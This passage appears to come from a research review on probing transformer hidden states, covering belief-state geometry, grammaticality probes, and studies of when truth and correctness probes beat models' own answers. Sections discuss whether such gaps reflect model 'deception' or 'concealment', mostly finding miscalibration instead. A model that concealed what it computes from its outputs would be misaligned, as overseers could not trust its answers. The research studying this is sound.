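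### Recovering known beliefs from a network

Good predictions don't show what form the beliefs take inside a network. To find out, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used processes simple enough for them to calculate the ideal belief after any text. (The residual stream is the series of hidden states that each layer adds to.)

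Their main example, the Mess3 process, has three source states and three letters, A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its current state with a probability of 90% or moves to either of the others with a probability of 5% each. It then writes the new state's own letter 85% of the time and each of the other two letters 7.5% of the time. If $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ and writing $x$, the belief after seeing $x$ is

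$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new beliefs sum to one. Starting from equal beliefs, one A raises the probability of the first state to 85%. A second A raises it to 97%, while a B instead lowers it to 36% and puts the second state ahead at 59%.

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter, and never showed it the source states. They then ran it on all possible inputs and used linear regression to find the matrix $W$ and constant $c$ that best turned each hidden state $a$ into the ideal belief $b$:

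$$\min_{W,c}\sum_i \lVert b_i-(Wa_i+c)\rVert^2$$

Three probabilities that sum to one can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The ideal beliefs for Mess3 form a fractal in this triangle, because each new letter moves every possible belief into a smaller region, and the next letter does the same to the result. When Shai and colleagues applied the fitted map to the 64 numbers in the last layer's hidden state, the points formed nearly the same fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

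A regression with 64 inputs might produce an impressive picture by chance, so the researchers ran several controls. When they fitted the map on 20% of the texts and applied it to the rest, the error was similar. When they shuffled the beliefs, so that each hidden state was labeled with the belief for another text, the fitted map sent every point to the middle of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually over training, which rules out the architecture alone as its cause.

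For the question of what an output leaves out, though, Mess3 is the wrong test. From the transition probabilities, the chance that the next letter is A is

$$P(A \mid \text{text}) = 0.114 + 0.659\,\eta_1$$

and the same holds for B and C with the other two beliefs. An output of 71% for A therefore implies a belief of 90% in the first state. Anyone could work out the beliefs from the output distribution alone. The probe does show that the network holds them in a form that a linear map can read, which isn't automatic, since the last hidden state is linearly related to logits and not to probabilities.

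Their other process, called RRXOR, is the better test. It generates two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. Suppose a reader knows where a group of three begins and has seen its first bit. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first bit was. But if the second bit is 1, the third must be 1 if the first was 0, and 0 if the first was 1. A network that did not retain the first bit could still predict the second as well as possible, but would have only an even chance of guessing the third.

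The ideal predictor for RRXOR has 36 belief states, many with the same next-bit probabilities. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of these states. Distances between the ideal beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in the measured distances ($R^2 = 0.95$), while distances between the ideal next-bit probabilities accounted for 31%. The network therefore represented many belief states differently even though they have the same next-bit probabilities.

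For Mess3, single layers, including the last, represented these beliefs well, but for RRXOR the regression succeeded only when it had the hidden states from all layers at once. The transformer's structure may explain this. The last layer's hidden state at a position is used only to predict the next symbol, so it can drop whatever that prediction doesn't need. Later positions read from the earlier layers, so information about the more distant future has to be there, and a probe on the last layer alone could miss it.

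These experiments can settle some questions that most probing studies can't, because each text has a known, exact target and a researcher can construct cases in which the belief changes but the next-symbol distribution doesn't. They show less about how the network arrives at its predictions. Shai and colleagues say they established that the network represents beliefs but did not test whether it uses that representation to carry out Bayesian updates. They also mention a hand-built transformer that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so a linear probe could fail on a network that predicts perfectly.

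### How close the network comes to the ideal

The labels in these regressions are an ideal observer's beliefs, and the network's own version may differ. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how a one-layer transformer builds the Mess3 beliefs. Bayes' rule works through the text in order, and each update depends on the last. Attention instead handles all positions in parallel and adds up their contributions. They found that it computes something close to

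$$P(S_d) + \sum_{s \le d}\big[P(S_d \mid z_s) - P(S_d)\big]$$

where $S_d$ is the source state at position $d$ and $z_s$ is the letter at position $s$. Each letter pushes the belief by the amount it would justify if it were the only letter known, and the push fades with distance. With the 2024 version of Mess3, two As in a row would give the first state 33% + 52% + 44% = 129% by this formula, where the correct belief is 97%. The points after the attention step do form a fractal, but a visibly different one from the ideal beliefs. The feed-forward step that follows then produces a close match. So at the halfway stage the network has something that works like a running tally of evidence and isn't yet a probability distribution, although a probe trained on ideal beliefs would still return numbers for it.

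Longer training doesn't remove every difference. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for ten times as long as the original experiment, and both the prediction loss and the probe's error kept falling. In a single run a hundred times as long as the original, the probe's error eventually began to rise, then seemed to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network passed close to the ideal representation on its way to a nearby one that a transformer of its size can express. If so, the probe's remaining error partly measures how far the network's representation is from the ideal one. One run is weak evidence, but it raises the possibility that a probe's target describes even a very well-trained network slightly wrongly.

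### From toy processes towards natural text

In natural-language text, the writer's language, topic, tone and place in the argument can combine in too many ways for a hidden state of a few thousand numbers to hold a separate probability for each combination. Shai and colleagues concluded in 2024 that any beliefs a model has about these combinations must be compressed.

One possible compression is to keep a separate belief about each factor. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five processes side by side and merged their symbols into single tokens, so that nothing in the data marked the five parts. A joint belief over all five would vary in 242 dimensions, but the trained networks used about 10, the number needed for five separate beliefs. This makes belief states in large models more plausible. However, each factor's belief in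 these processes corresponds one-to-one with the distribution over that factor's next symbol, so these processes, like Mess3, can't show that a network holds more information than its output does.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B, an ordinary pretrained model, long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's output distribution came close to the true one. Probes identified which of nine means the distribution had, with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. The hidden states for different means and spreads lay along smooth curves, and the output distributions formed a matching pattern.

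The output distribution can also leave unclear whether its width comes from uncertainty about the mean or from the spread of the numbers themselves. Suppose a predictor uses a fixed standard deviation of 100 for the numbers and an estimated mean of 500, with a standard deviation of 100 on that estimate. Its distribution for the next number has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100^2+100^2}$, or about 141. A second predictor with a fixed mean of 500 and a fixed standard deviation of 141 gives the same distribution. If the next number is 700, the first predictor raises its estimate of the mean to 600, while the second keeps its mean at 500. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean from 300 to 700 partway through a list, the model's output soon centred on 700 but stayed too wide for about 300 tokens. The width alone doesn't show which source of uncertainty was responsible. Probes trained to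 predict the true mean don't show this either, since they had no labels for uncertainty about the mean.

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) generated realistic text with a hidden variable about which the ideal belief is known. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea added one of eight unrelated feature directions to its hidden states at every token, which slightly shifted its choice of words. The directions were arranged in a ring, and at each token the active one had a 95% chance of staying the same and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea could compute the model's word probabilities under each direction, and so used Bayes' rule to calculate the ideal belief about which one was active.

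A small transformer trained from scratch on the documents alone learned to track the active direction. A linear probe on its hidden states predicted the ideal observer's beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.49. The probe's top choice was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for the ideal observer, which had access to the writer's probabilities.

As a control, Jerpelea trained another transformer on documents in which the active direction jumped to any of the other seven instead of a neighbour. Tested on the original documents, it reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 and was right 52% of the time, although it had not been trained on the ring. Recognising the flavour of recent words therefore accounts for most of the probe's success, and knowledge of how the directions follow one another accounts for the remaining 0.08 of $R^2$. The two networks did equally well on text before the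 first switch, where that knowledge is useless, which supports this interpretation. Jerpelea compares the probe with the ideal observer and not with the network's own next-word distribution, so it remains unknown how much of this information the output also contains.

Nobody has a list of source states to check against for text that people wrote. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose joint activity fills a triangle or a similar shape, as beliefs about a few states would. Levinson tested whether the position inside the shape predicted the model's next-word probabilities better than any single feature in the group. Five of the 13 candidate groups passed on at least one of two sets of samples, and none of three randomly assembled groups did. One of the five seemed to distinguish first, second and third person.

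Levinson calls this preliminary, since other correlated features of the text could produce the same shapes. The test would also miss beliefs like those in RRXOR, which matter only later, because it selects groups that help predict the next word. At present, the case that large language models keep belief states about ordinary text rests mostly on theory and on analogy with small networks. The theory is fairly persuasive, because a model that discarded information it would need later would predict worse, but it doesn't show which states a particular model tracks.

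### Grammatical sentences and probable sentences

Grammar is an example from real language that people can label. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but people often make this mistake. A grammatical sentence about a key too rusty to fit its keyhole is probably much rarer. A model that gives the ungrammatical sentence a higher probability is doing what its training rewards, and a probe that labels that sentence ungrammatical is also correct.

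This comparison uses the probability of the whole string of words, which depends on how common the words are, how long the sentence is and how plausible its meaning is, as well as on grammar. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* tested whether hidden states mark grammar separately. The study trained a logistic probe on 50,000 grammatical sentences from newspapers and books, and on ungrammatical ones made by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. It then compared the probe with the average log probability per token on sentences that linguists had written or collected.

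In all six base models, the probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than string probability did, but its advantage depended on whether the sentences were matched. When Gemma-2-9B was tested on Dutch with a probe trained only on English, string probability identified the grammatical sentence in 86% of closely matched pairs, and the probe did so in 84%. For ranking unmatched sentences, the probe had an AUC of 0.73 and string probability 0.63. Grammar determines which sentence in a matched pair is more probable because the words and meaning are nearly the same, whereas differences in words and meaning outweigh its effect across unrelated sentences.

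But string probability did substantially better than the probe on pairs in which both sentences are grammatical and one describes something implausible, such as "The meal cooked the chef." If the probe had merely found a cleaner measure of string probability, it should have done well on both tasks.

Across the six models and three sets of English sentences, the rank correlation between probe scores and string probabilities ranged from 0.09 to 0.47. A low correlation is weak evidence by itself, because a noisy probe would also produce one. The hidden states still contain information about probability despite the low correlation. A separate linear regression on the last token's hidden state, the same vector the probe uses, recovered 51% to 68% of the variation in average log probability.

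Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, separated the two properties on purpose. They used a simpler probe on 25 models. It averages the hidden states of the grammatical sentences, averages those of the ungrammatical ones, and takes the difference between the two averages as its weights:

$$q(\text{grammatical}\mid h)=\sigma(\theta\cdot h),\qquad \theta=\mu_{\text{gram}}-\mu_{\text{ungram}}$$

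In the critical experiment, the grammatical training sentences came from the least probable fifth of the material and the ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. A probe that relied on probability would have learned to classify improbable sentences as grammatical, and would have failed on new sentences, where the grammatical ones are usually more probable. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model, and in some it rose. Training on sentences whose probability agreed with their grammaticality also had little effect, changing accuracy by between −2.6 and +1.5 points.

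This is much stronger evidence than the correlations are that the probe isn't just reading off probability. But the signal is modest. Even in the five models with the strongest results, successful probes classified only about 67% of English sentences correctly. Li and Kim also found that on matched pairs, string probability did better than the probe by up to 13 points in small models, while the probe did better by up to 7 points in some larger ones. Neither measure captures everything the other does, and Li and Kim recommend using both.

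The probe's percentages are even less meaningful than a logistic probe's, because no training step fits the size of the weights to the labels. Only their ranking and whether each one is above or below 50% are informative.

Li and Kim also tested whether the probe tracks a general sense that something is wrong with a sentence. Probes trained on one grammatical contrast succeeded on 56% of tests with grammatical contrasts, but grammar probes succeeded on only 11% of tests with other properties, such as plausibility and truth. Removing the direction shared with those properties left the grammar probes nearly as accurate as before, so the overlap between grammar and those properties explains little of the probes' success.

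Li and Kim also found that the signal appears at the word where a sentence goes wrong, such as "likes" in "These dogs likes to jump", and is still there at the full stop. Belief states may explain why a next-word predictor keeps it that long: if a text contains one mistake, its author may be a learner or a careless typist, and more mistakes are likely to follow. Li and Kim point to a similar proposal by Ravfogel and colleagues (2025) that models learn to separate true statements from false ones because each kind tends to appear near others of the same kind. Researchers could use models with public training data to check whether grammatical errors cluster in the same way, but Li and Kim leave this to future work.

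## Why truth probes and model answers disagree

Truth probes have drawn more attention than probes for grammar because a model can appear deceptive when it writes falsehoods that its hidden states separate from truths. On several sets of questions, a probe trained on labelled answers judged them more accurately than the model did when researchers prompted it directly. Some advantage is expected, since an output can't carry more information than the hidden states that produced it. But the size of the advantage depends heavily on what researchers count as the model's answer, and in one striking case most of it disappears when they correct a single number.

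### Early evidence against the lying interpretation

Liu and colleagues tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J, language models from 2019 and 2021. For each question, they compared which of two answers the model gave the higher probability with which one a logistic probe chose. They had trained the probe on the last layer's hidden states to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The questions came from BoolQ (yes/no questions based on web searches), SciQ (science exam questions, cut down to one right and one wrong answer) and CREAK (true and false statements written by crowdworkers).

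| Questions | Model | Output accuracy | Probe accuracy | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | no gain |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | no gain |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

If the models were lying, most of the probe's extra correct answers should come from cases where the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. Liu and colleagues call this class "deception", to match earlier work, but they don't claim the models intended anything. They distinguish it from confabulation, where the output is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure, and from heterogeneity, where the output and the probe do better on different questions. The Sydney case is closer to confabulation than to deception, because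 the probe gives "no" only 70%.

Confident contradictions were rare on BoolQ and SciQ, and on both datasets the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Only CREAK had many cases in the deception class, and the probe also made many errors there. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probe's advantage to better calibration on questions where its confidence was low. If the output gives the right answer a probability of 10% and the probe gives it 55%, the probe is counted as correct, but 55% is weak evidence that the model represented the right answer internally.

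The last column of the table shows results for a weighted average of the probe's probability and the model's output probability, with the weight chosen on 500 separate questions. The average did better than the probe alone in four of the six cases, so the output contained some information that the linear probe did not capture. This fits poorly with the idea that the truth is available from the probe but hidden in the output.

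The probe also learned from labelled examples, while the model answered without any. Stephen Casper, who presented the work for Liu and colleagues, said that this difference in training probably explains why the probe was better calibrated. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs, its outputs beat the probe by 6.9% on SciQ and 4.0% on CREAK, although the probe still led by 1.7% on BoolQ. Fine-tuning changes the model, though, so the comparison shows the effect of the labelled examples, not that the original outputs contained the answers.

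Liu and colleagues used one prompt per experiment, and they think a better prompt could have changed the results, especially on CREAK, where the model outputs were 50% to 51% accurate, about the same as guessing. A model can score this low because its output probabilities don't distinguish true statements from false ones. It can also score this low when they do, if it gives nearly every statement the same answer. Accuracy alone can't show which happened.

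### A good ranking with a bad threshold

Suppose a model judges four statements by answering YES or NO. Its margins (YES minus NO) are 6 and 5 for the two true statements and 3 and 2 for the two false ones. The model answers YES whenever the margin is above 0, so it answers YES to all four and is right half the time. Yet both true statements have higher margins than both false ones, so the AUC is 1. A threshold of 4 would make all four answers right.

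| Statement | Margin | Probability of YES | Margin minus 4 | New probability of YES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 6 | 99.8% | 2 | 88% |
| True | 5 | 99.3% | 1 | 73% |
| False | 3 | 95% | −1 | 27% |
| False | 2 | 88% | −2 | 12% |

A probe that got all four right would beat the model's answers by 50 points without improving on the ranking in its output.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) describes a real model that behaves much like this. The researchers gave Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the premises of an argument and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. The arguments had 30 logical structures, each written out for 20 topics. Half of the 1,200 candidates were valid conclusions, and the other half were invalid copies with one change of meaning, usually from positive to negative or the reverse.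 The model answered YES to all 1,200, and to 503 further invalid conclusions that the researchers had generated by fixed rules.

Villuri and colleagues trained a logistic probe on layer 18 that ranked the valid conclusions above the invalid ones with an AUC of 0.964. They trained it on 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure, so it couldn't succeed by recognising a familiar form of argument. The model's own margin also ranked the conclusions well without any training, with an AUC of 0.887, but every margin was positive. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, compared with about 2.5 in the example with four statements.

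The researchers then fitted a single new threshold on 29 structures and applied it to the thirtieth. The threshold was about 2.9, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. At a margin of 2.9, the model assigns YES a probability of about 95%, so that was the dividing line between YES and NO on this prompt.

Placing the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and needed no labelled examples, but it relied on knowing that half the conclusions were valid. If 90 out of 100 had been valid, a median threshold would still have rejected 50, including at least 40 valid ones. Another common method, which replaces the real content with a meaningless placeholder to measure the model's bias towards YES, raised accuracy only to 55.9%.

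Four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect as the new threshold. They reduced the offset from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01 and raised accuracy to about 82%, while the AUC barely moved, from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples therefore seem mostly to have changed how readily the model answers YES, and to have done little for its logic. (Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy further, to 90.2%, which a shift of the threshold couldn't have done.)

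The offset also explains much of the effect of rewording a prompt. Villuri and colleagues varied the phrasing, the answer words and the order of the options for five models. Across 90 such combinations, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew (a rank correlation of −0.93), and it was at chance when the offset exceeded about two standard deviations. The margin's AUC varied much less than accuracy. But no single threshold works for every prompt. A threshold fitted to one phrasing gave between 63% and 83% accuracy on another.

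A general lean towards YES explains many of the small model's errors better than deception does. Liu and colleagues' definitions would probably still count these errors as deception, because the output is confidently wrong and the probe is right. The same lean could explain the CREAK results, and the AUC of the outputs on CREAK would help to test this.

### How much the probe adds

Larger models in the same family had much less of this problem:

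| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when choosing only between YES and NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Comparing the model's probabilities for YES and NO directly avoids this formatting failure.

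Villuri and colleagues describe the probe's remaining advantage as real but thin, since its lead in AUC shrinks from 0.076 to 0.008. This seems fair for 8B but too dismissive for 0.6B. At that size, the margin's AUC of 0.887 means it ranks 11.3% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 3.6% for the probe. With the threshold fixed, the small model is wrong 19% of the time and the probe about 10%. At 4B, the probe was right on 52 of the model's 82 errors, but the probe's overall accuracy of 95.0% implies that it also got about 30 items wrong that the model had answered correctly.

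Even when a probe beats the corrected margin, the output may still contain the information. The probe has a fitted weight for every number in the hidden state, whereas the corrected margin has only one fitted number. Training a second classifier on the output's logits would give a closer comparison. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this with Pythia-1.4B on a task where the prompt pairs names with items and the model has to recall the item for one name. On the trials that the fully trained model got wrong, a classifier trained on the last hidden state had no detectable advantage over one trained only on the logits of the candidate items. However, the two classifiers were right on just 14% and 18% of these trials, respectively, and guessing among the six items in the prompt would give 17%. With accuracy so close to chance, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

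Some of the probe's success in the logic task also came from cues unrelated to logic. A probe on hidden states from the conclusion without its premises still had an AUC of 0.817, presumably because many of the altered conclusions sound odd. When the invalid conclusion only swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, that probe's AUC dropped to 0.592, while the probe with access to the premises had 0.915. So the hidden states do contain information about validity that depends on the premises, but the overall AUC of 0.964 also reflects how plausible the conclusions sound.

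### Miscalibration, concealment and absence

Villuri and colleagues propose using the margin and the probe together to diagnose a model whose answers carry no information:

| Diagnosis | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | High | High | A new threshold, or a prompt that shifts the margins |
| Concealment | About 0.5 | High | Only access to the hidden states |
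| Absence | Low | Low | Nothing that uses this model's existing computation |

Here, "concealment" means that the model computes the verdict but the unembedding doesn't carry it into the output. The term doesn't imply intent. Whether the verdict counts as absent depends on the probe, because a more flexible probe might find information that a linear one misses.

The researchers built a task in which the wording of a statement doesn't reveal whether it is true, to check that a probe doesn't find a signal everywhere. An ant starts at the centre of a grid and follows instructions such as "move 3 units left". The model then judges a statement about where the ant ends up. Each false position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so true and false positions are equally common and look alike. A probe given only the statement had an AUC of 0.500.

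Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, which is close to an absence of signal. On paths of two or three moves, the margin had 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The probe's lead of 0.118 on these shorter paths is larger than its lead on the logic task, and the margin is so close to chance that a new threshold would help little. This looks more like concealment of a weak signal than miscalibration. The result comes from one small model on one artificial task, but it counts against the idea that a bad threshold explains nearly all of the disagreement.

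Other failures don't fit any of the three diagnoses. When the prompt told the 4B model to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't, the margin had an AUC of 0.03 under one order of the options, meaning it separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but in the wrong direction. Swapping the two answers would fix this, but no choice of threshold can.

Miscalibration and concealment also seem to be poor explanations for the wrong answers to cause-and-effect questions in Ding and Zhang's study. Platt scaling can move the threshold, but it left the Yes/No answers about as bad as before. If it were concealment, changing the question shouldn't have helped. But Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.263 on the ordinary question and 0.988 when it had to choose between two lettered options, one for each direction of cause and effect, so it could use the information in the second format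 but not the first.

The probe can also be at fault. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their original labels were partly confounded with question format. In a stricter test, they left two kinds of question out of the probe's training. On one of them, the probe's accuracy was 8%, while the model's own answers were all correct.

Villuri and colleagues tested no models larger than 8B, but larger models can also lean towards one answer. *RBCorr* (2026) found a moderate lean towards "No" on yes/no questions in all the models it tested, although larger and instruction-tuned models usually had less response bias. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found extreme leanings in current instruction-tuned and reasoning models, some towards yes and others towards no. It suggests that recalibration can often remove them.

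A model can lean towards "yes" for several reasons. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that a "yes" combines a verdict on the claim, a choice of word and often a position in the list of options. In 1.35 million trials with ten frontier models, the contribution of each varied between models, and the largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the form of the answer. Villuri and colleagues' small model seems to favour the word itself. When they negated the question, so that NO became the correct reply to a valid conclusion, the model still mostly answered YES and its accuracy fell to 38%. A 95% probability of YES may therefore be weak evidence of the model's verdict.

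### Hidden knowledge in open questions

A threshold can decide between two answers, but most factual questions have many possible answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, studied questions such as "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" They define how well a model knows the answer relative to a scoring method. For a question $q$, they take every pair of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible incorrect one $\tilde a$, and calculate the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score $S$:

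$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of pairs, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. This measure resembles AUC, except that it compares only answers to the same question. A model has hidden knowledge if some score computed from its hidden states (an internal score) gives a significantly higher average $K$ than every score that uses only its token probabilities (an external score).

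Gekhman and colleagues tried three external scores. Two are the probability that the model writes the answer and a length-normalised version of that probability. The third, P(True), is the probability the model gives to the option meaning "correct" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. Their internal score is a logistic probe on the hidden states for the question and answer together. They tested versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model wrote its most likely answer and 1,000 random samples at temperature 1, and a separate language model graded them. The samples didn't include the reference answer for 64% of questions, so the researchers added it in those cases.

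The probe had the highest $K$ in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its $K$ was on average 40% higher than that of the best external score (for example, 0.70 compared with 0.50). The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, which shows that the models could recognise some correct answers that they were unlikely to write.

Gemma's scores for the Volvo question show all of this in one case. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo, but BMW makes an engine with the same name:

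| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

There are eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The probability of writing the answer is higher for the correct one in three pairs, P(True) is higher in five, and the probe's score is higher in all eight. By the paper's definition, the model therefore has perfect knowledge of this fact. But the probe gives every answer less than 50%. Read as probabilities, its scores would mean that "Volvo" is very probably wrong, so a model can have perfect knowledge in this sense even when the probe is poorly calibrated.

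Villuri and colleagues' main explanation, a general bias towards "correct", can't account for this gap, because adding the same amount to every answer's score leaves $K$ unchanged. To produce the gap, the external scores would have to favour wrong answers in particular, as P(True) does when it is higher for "BMW" than for "Volvo".

In the most extreme cases, which made up 9% of questions, the model never wrote a correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect one. The model's failure to generate correct answers also limits what the probe can do in practice. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the researchers added the missing reference answers to the list.

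These results are good evidence that the probe ranks answers better than the usual output scores do. They are weaker evidence that the outputs lack the information, which the definition strictly requires, because the researchers tested three external scores and none was trained on labelled answers, as the probe was. A classifier trained on several output probabilities might close part of the gap.

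### What the text of an answer gives away

A probe that reads the model's answer can also use clues that any reader could see in the text. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the hidden states of answer tokens. These probes detected errors better than existing methods, but what they learned was specific to particular skills. The researchers concluded that models encode information about whether their outputs are true.

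Villuri and colleagues tested this kind of claim by having their models write the conclusions of arguments instead of judging them. As a baseline, they used ten features of the written answer, such as its length, format and completeness. With careful grading of the 4B model's answers, these features predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe on the hidden states. Combining the two did no better than the features alone. The features worked well because the models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, which are errors visible in the text.

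The grading method also mattered. Automatic keyword matching marked 15.7% of answers as correct, while two stronger language models using a rubric accepted only 5.5%. Keyword labels depend partly on an answer's wording, so any information about wording in the hidden states helps a probe predict them. The probe can then look successful, even on new kinds of argument, without detecting whether the conclusion is right.

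This result does not apply directly to *Inside-Out*, because its answers are mostly short names, and "BMW" is as complete an answer as "Volvo". *Inside-Out* also compares answers within a question, so the probe gains nothing by recognising easy questions. Its grader agreed with human checks more than 99% of the time.

Surface clues could still have helped the probe. In its training set, every correct answer matched the reference wording exactly, while the incorrect ones were sampled at a temperature of 2, which makes odd wording more likely. The probe may have learned to give higher scores to names that look like database entries, which would help it most with the reference answers that the researchers added by hand. Testing a probe that is given the answers without their questions, as in the ant task, would show how much this matters. For now, *Inside-Out* is still better evidence for hidden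 knowledge than studies that check each written answer separately.

The two studies' results may also differ because their tasks do. In the logic task, the premises in the prompt settle the answer, and by 4B the model works it out and reports it well. The other task requires recalling facts such as who made an obscure bus, which depends on what the model retained from training. A gap between the probe and the model's answers could persist on such questions long after it has closed for logic.

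Other attempts to measure what hidden states add have mostly found small gains. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) first combined all the signals they could get without hidden states, including the prompt, the answer's text, token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples. Adding hidden states then raised the AUC by about 0.004 on recalling cybersecurity catalogue codes and by 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. The recall task left little room for improvement, since for one model the code alone predicted with an AUC of 0.983 whether the model had invented it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that a probe for correctness was at most about 3 percentage points more accurate than the best prompt-based baseline, a difference within the noise.

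Some comparisons on multiple-choice questions show much larger gains. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) scored each option by how far its hidden state pointed in a direction computed from fifty labelled examples. On two sets of factual questions, this beat the probability of the option's text by up to 32 percentage points. But the probability of a text also depends on its length and on how common its wording is, so a large lead over it doesn't show that the model's outputs lack the information.

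In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), linear models fitted to hidden states with a few dozen labelled examples also often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's written answers did. This held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including one that reasons at length. The method could beat the written answers even without labelled examples of the target statistic, so those labels can't fully explain the advantage. But a written answer is one number from the language model's distribution over possible answers, and the average of that distribution might be closer to the truth.

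## Probes that estimate whether the model is right

A correctness probe estimates whether the answer a model has given is right. To train one, a researcher has the model answer many questions, marks each answer right or wrong, and fits the probe to these marks. The probe's probability is an estimate of the model's reliability, which differs from both the probability that a claim is true and the probability that the model will make it.

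In the Sydney case, the model assigns 90% probability to "yes", and a truth probe assigns 30% to the claim that Sydney is the capital. If the model answers "yes", a correctness probe that agrees with the truth probe should give 30%. If the model answers "no", the correctness probe should give 70%, since "no" is right whenever the claim is false. Fine-tuning the model to always answer "no" would change the value the correctness probe should give from 30% to 70%, even though Australia's capital would be the same.

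*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues, which predates these probes, as early evidence that language models can judge fairly accurately whether answers to multiple-choice questions are correct. P(True), one of the output scores that Gekhman and colleagues compared with their probe, comes from the same study. Researchers use correctness probes to look for a similar estimate in the model's hidden states.

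### A forecaster's probe and its stated confidence

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, applied such probes to Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B with extra training in forecasting. The questions come from the OpenForesight dataset and concern news events, such as which court will hold the first hearing for a rapper charged with a terror offence. Most questions come with five news articles. The model writes out its reasoning, a short answer, and a probability that the answer is correct. Another language model marks the answer.

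The prompt specifies that the model's probability will be graded by its Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A stated 70% scores 0.09 if the answer is right and 0.49 if it is wrong. A forecaster gets the lowest, and so best, average score by stating the probability it expects.

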